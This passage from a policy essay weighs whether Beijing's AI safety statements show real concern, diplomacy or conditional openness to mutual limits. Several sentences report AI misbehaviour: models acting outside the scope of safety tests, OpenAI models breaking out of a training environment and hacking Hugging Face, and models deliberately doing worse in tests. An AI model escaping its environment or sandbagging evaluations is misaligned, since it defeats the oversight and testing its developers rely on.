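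Channing Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, adds that restraint has few powerful supporters in Beijing. Lee works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a security-minded American think tank. In her account, Chinese officials weigh speed against the Party's control over information, data and social order, whereas Americans weigh it against safety. Her main evidence is an essay that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published in September 2026. Chen listed six kinds of AI risk and began with political security, warning that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could set off unrest. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, also highlighted the threat to the political regime. Chen proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring and more domestic technology,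 but not slower development.

The state's targets also support this reading. The "AI+" plan aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. "Intelligentization" has been a formal goal of military doctrine since 2019, and Lee finds little sign of anyone arguing for restraint there. She accepts that a community concerned with frontier risk exists, but thinks it has far less authority than the security and industrial ministries.

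A sceptic concludes from these premises that Beijing will discuss safety when doing so is useful and decline any limit that requires it to give something up. None of the analysts above states this so bluntly, and Lee describes Chinese companies' safety work as real.

The best objection to the sceptical reading is that a government trying to win over Laos or Kenya hardly needs nine pages on the risks of agents. It has even less need to admit that nobody can update every copy of an open model, which undermines its own offer of open source. Sceptics can reply that warnings to domestic readers are also useful, because they justify closer supervision of companies. Lee asks whose control Xi means by "human control". The sceptics' reply is convincing for rules on content and fake videos, but less so for TC260's passage on models that deliberately do worse in tests, which would be a strange pretext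 to invent.

A single document often fits both readings. Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China describes a white paper as apparently the first from the central government to highlight the risk of AI combined with dual-use chemicals. The newsletter also offers a diplomatic explanation, that the drafters may have wanted to draw attention to a workshop on AI that China had led at the international chemical weapons watchdog.

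### Xiaomeng Lu on the approach to the frontier

Lu argues that Beijing took model safety more seriously as Chinese models neared the frontier, and hers is the most useful account of why the language changed when it did. She points to the 2025 Call for AI Red Lines, in which more than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state urged the UN to set binding thresholds. Beijing has a growing incentive to show such people that it understands their concerns.

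Lu then leaves open whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic" and whether action will follow, probably because her argument contains two mechanisms that could explain the shift. She spells out the first, which is reputation. The second is exposure, because a company with a near-frontier model risks the accidents such a model can cause. Such accidents have begun to happen. German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 among the models that acted outside the intended scope of their safety tests, in a period when OpenAI's models had broken out of a training environment and hacked the model platform Hugging Face.

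Concern for China's reputation and concern about its exposure to AI risks usually lead officials to give the same speeches, but they should lead to different rules. A rule on models that companies use only internally would reduce the danger but impress almost nobody abroad. China's measures on generative AI exempt such models. If Beijing closed that gap without publicity, it would be good evidence that concern about exposure influences its policy.

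Under either the "strategic" or the "opportunistic" reading, the Chinese government need not fear AI, but this may matter little to a foreign negotiator. Whether its commitment to safety rules will last matters more. A government that adopts such rules as a long-term strategy can keep them for decades without fearing AI, while an opportunistic one will drop them when the market or its audience changes. A few years of statements are too short a record to show which description fits.

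### Equal terms as the price

On the conditional reading, Chinese officials believe that some AI risks are real and shared, and they regard any limit that keeps the United States ahead as containment. They would therefore accept a limit that bound both countries equally, which would probably mean concessions on chips.

*The News International*, summarising *The Guardian*'s experts, says that rejecting Amodei's approach is different from rejecting his concerns. Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, because Beijing sees AI as a "core sovereignty capability". Some analysts already regard the chip controls as a slowdown imposed on China alone, which would make a pause the second slowdown Beijing is asked to accept.

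Chinese commentators often combine the two claims. The Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes experts who think both sides of the American debate want to contain China. Two days earlier, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), in the same newspaper, reported an expert's view that no winner can escape AI's risks and that cooperation is the only way forward.

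According to *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, the Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute accuses Washington of trying to consolidate technological dominance and insists that a few developed countries must not dictate the rules. It also lists six areas where cooperation remains feasible, one of which is joint governance of "extreme high-risk AI", including models that could help someone make a biological weapon. The list does not commit any ministry to anything, but it is what one would expect if China's openness were conditional.

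In September 2026 the Chinese and US governments held an AI dialogue within their eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials who are already discussing tariffs can also readily negotiate over AI safety and chips together. That would suit a government that wanted a fair limit, and equally one that wanted to offer safety commitments in exchange for chips.

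The serious problem with the conditional reading is that it can explain almost anything Beijing does. If Beijing refuses an offer, supporters of this reading can say the terms were unequal. If Beijing's condition for accepting limits is an end to American chip controls, and Washington will never agree to that, conditional openness has the same effect as refusal.

Defenders of the conditional reading can point to a step Beijing accepted while the chip controls were still in place. The Washington summit ended without a formal agreement on AI, but Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Small steps therefore do not seem to depend on equal treatment, and the condition applies to larger ones. Defenders should also define "equal" before the next offer. If Washington proposed the same ceiling on training runs for both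 countries, with inspections of both and relief from the chip controls, and Beijing still refused, the conditional reading would be wrong.

### What each reading predicts

| Reading | Prediction the other two do not share | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growing concern | A Chinese rule with tests for dangerous capabilities and a failing mark, adopted without waiting for the United States | Checkable; no such rule |
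| Diplomacy | Refusal of inspections and ceilings even when the terms are equal | Not checkable; nobody had offered equal terms |
| Conditional | Support for a limit that also binds China, with inspections, once the chip terms change | Not checkable, for the same reason |

Only the growing-concern reading implied a distinctive prediction that could be checked by December 2026, and so far that prediction has not come true. This counts only modestly against the reading, because the mandatory standard on AI agents is still in preparation and TC260 has usually taken more than a year to turn a new concern into a binding text.

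Beijing and Washington had also promised another round of their AI dialogue for November. Sheehan wanted it to produce a structured, continuing dialogue and a way to communicate about cross-border incidents, and Kyle Chan of Brookings thought both feasible. All three readings allow for such results, since a meeting requires little of either side. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, and Trump said the next day that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" on AI. China's short record of the meeting gives little more detail. Because only the American side has described the guardrails, they are hard to count as a Chinese commitment.

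One check on the conditional reading, whatever Washington does, is whether Beijing has stated the terms on which it would accept a mutual limit. A government willing to accept one has a reason to state its terms, and none of the main Chinese texts since 2023 does so. Beijing may simply not want to make the first offer, but the longer it leaves its terms unstated, the stronger the sceptics' case becomes.

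Any future Chinese agreement to binding limits on AI would also need careful reading. China has backed a ban on fully autonomous weapons but defined them so narrowly that hardly any real weapon would qualify. It could similarly support a red line for AI that no Chinese company was close to crossing. That would technically fit the conditional reading, but it would be in the spirit of the diplomacy reading.

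### Cheap statements and closed records

A statement helps to distinguish a government worried about AI risk from one that is merely being diplomatic only if the diplomatic one would be less likely to make it. Suppose, for illustration, that a worried government would give a speech on AI risk 95 per cent of the time, and a diplomatic one 80 per cent of the time, because a speech commits it to little. An observer who thought the two equally likely should, after hearing the speech, raise the probability that the government is worried only from 50 per cent to about 54 per cent (0.475 / (0.475 + 0.40)).

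Suppose that a government worried about AI risk would adopt a binding capability test within a year 30 per cent of the time, and a government acting mainly for diplomatic reasons would do so 5 per cent of the time. If the initial estimate that the government is worried is 50 per cent, a test would raise it to about 86 per cent. A year without a test would lower it only to about 42 per cent, because even worried governments usually take longer than that to act. A binding test would therefore be stronger evidence than a long series of speeches.

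Beijing could back its statements with actions that involve some sacrifice, such as stopping the release of a leading Chinese model on safety grounds and explaining why, or inviting foreign testers to examine it. TC260's admission about open models is a small sacrifice of this kind, since it embarrasses an industry that Beijing promotes. Statements that are easy to make can also become hard to abandon. Because Xi used the phrase "always under human control" before a world audience, an official who wants to drop it now has to explain the change.

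Outsiders also cannot see the deliberation. If *Qiushi* had not published Xi's full speech to the January 2026 Politburo session, analysts would have counted Xinhua's summary as evidence of indifference to loss of control. Analysts could instead overestimate the leadership's concern when editors add a phrase for effect that nobody in the room took seriously.

Foreigners also hear from an unrepresentative group. The Chinese experts who attend international safety meetings and answer reporters' questions are largely those who care about safety, and the people who plan military AI do not give interviews. Chan made a similar point at Brookings, saying that official talks matter because, unlike conversations among scholars, they show approval from the top in Beijing. Claims about Beijing's private position can even come from Washington. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to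 leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was also China's position.

Even if China's leadership sincerely committed to a treaty, it could still have trouble enforcing it. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that research on China's political economy gives clear reasons to expect treaty mechanisms to fail there. Local governments offer AI companies funding and cheaper rent, so a city that had just attracted a large data centre would be poorly suited to inspect it.

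### A refusal to slow down alone

Sceptics often cite China's response to the slowdown call, though the Foreign Ministry never took a position on slowing down as such. Even a flat refusal would have been weak evidence that China opposes a mutual limit. A government that most wanted both countries to slow down and one that most wanted both to race would each refuse to go first, because both would regard slowing down alone as the worst outcome. Amodei's essay also asked Washington to tighten the chip controls, which gave even a government that wanted a mutual slowdown another reason to refuse.

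Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, described the same logic in a personal blog post translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026). Liu expects AI to overtake him at the work he loves within about a year. But if he slacked off or sabotaged the training, he writes, other companies' models "would develop all the same" and end his career anyway. So he joins what he calls a cruel arms race. This reasoning does not show whether he would welcome a rule that stopped every company at once.

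The reasons given for a refusal are better evidence of openness to limits. Refusing because others would not stop leaves much more room for a mutual limit than refusing because development comes first. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, gave the second kind of reason at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that "development is paramount" and that restrictions should not hold AI back "simply because of one concern or another". Gong Ke, who heads another Chinese AI strategy institute, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, with strict safety requirements like those in civil aviation.

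Both men advise the government and do not speak for it, but their objections would apply to a limit on both countries as much as to a Chinese pause. As his one exception, Gao would restrict systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives, which is close to the red line many safety researchers want. The panel's moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, pointed out that the companies building the leading models may not know in advance when one will cross the boundaries they have set, which makes any such rule difficult.
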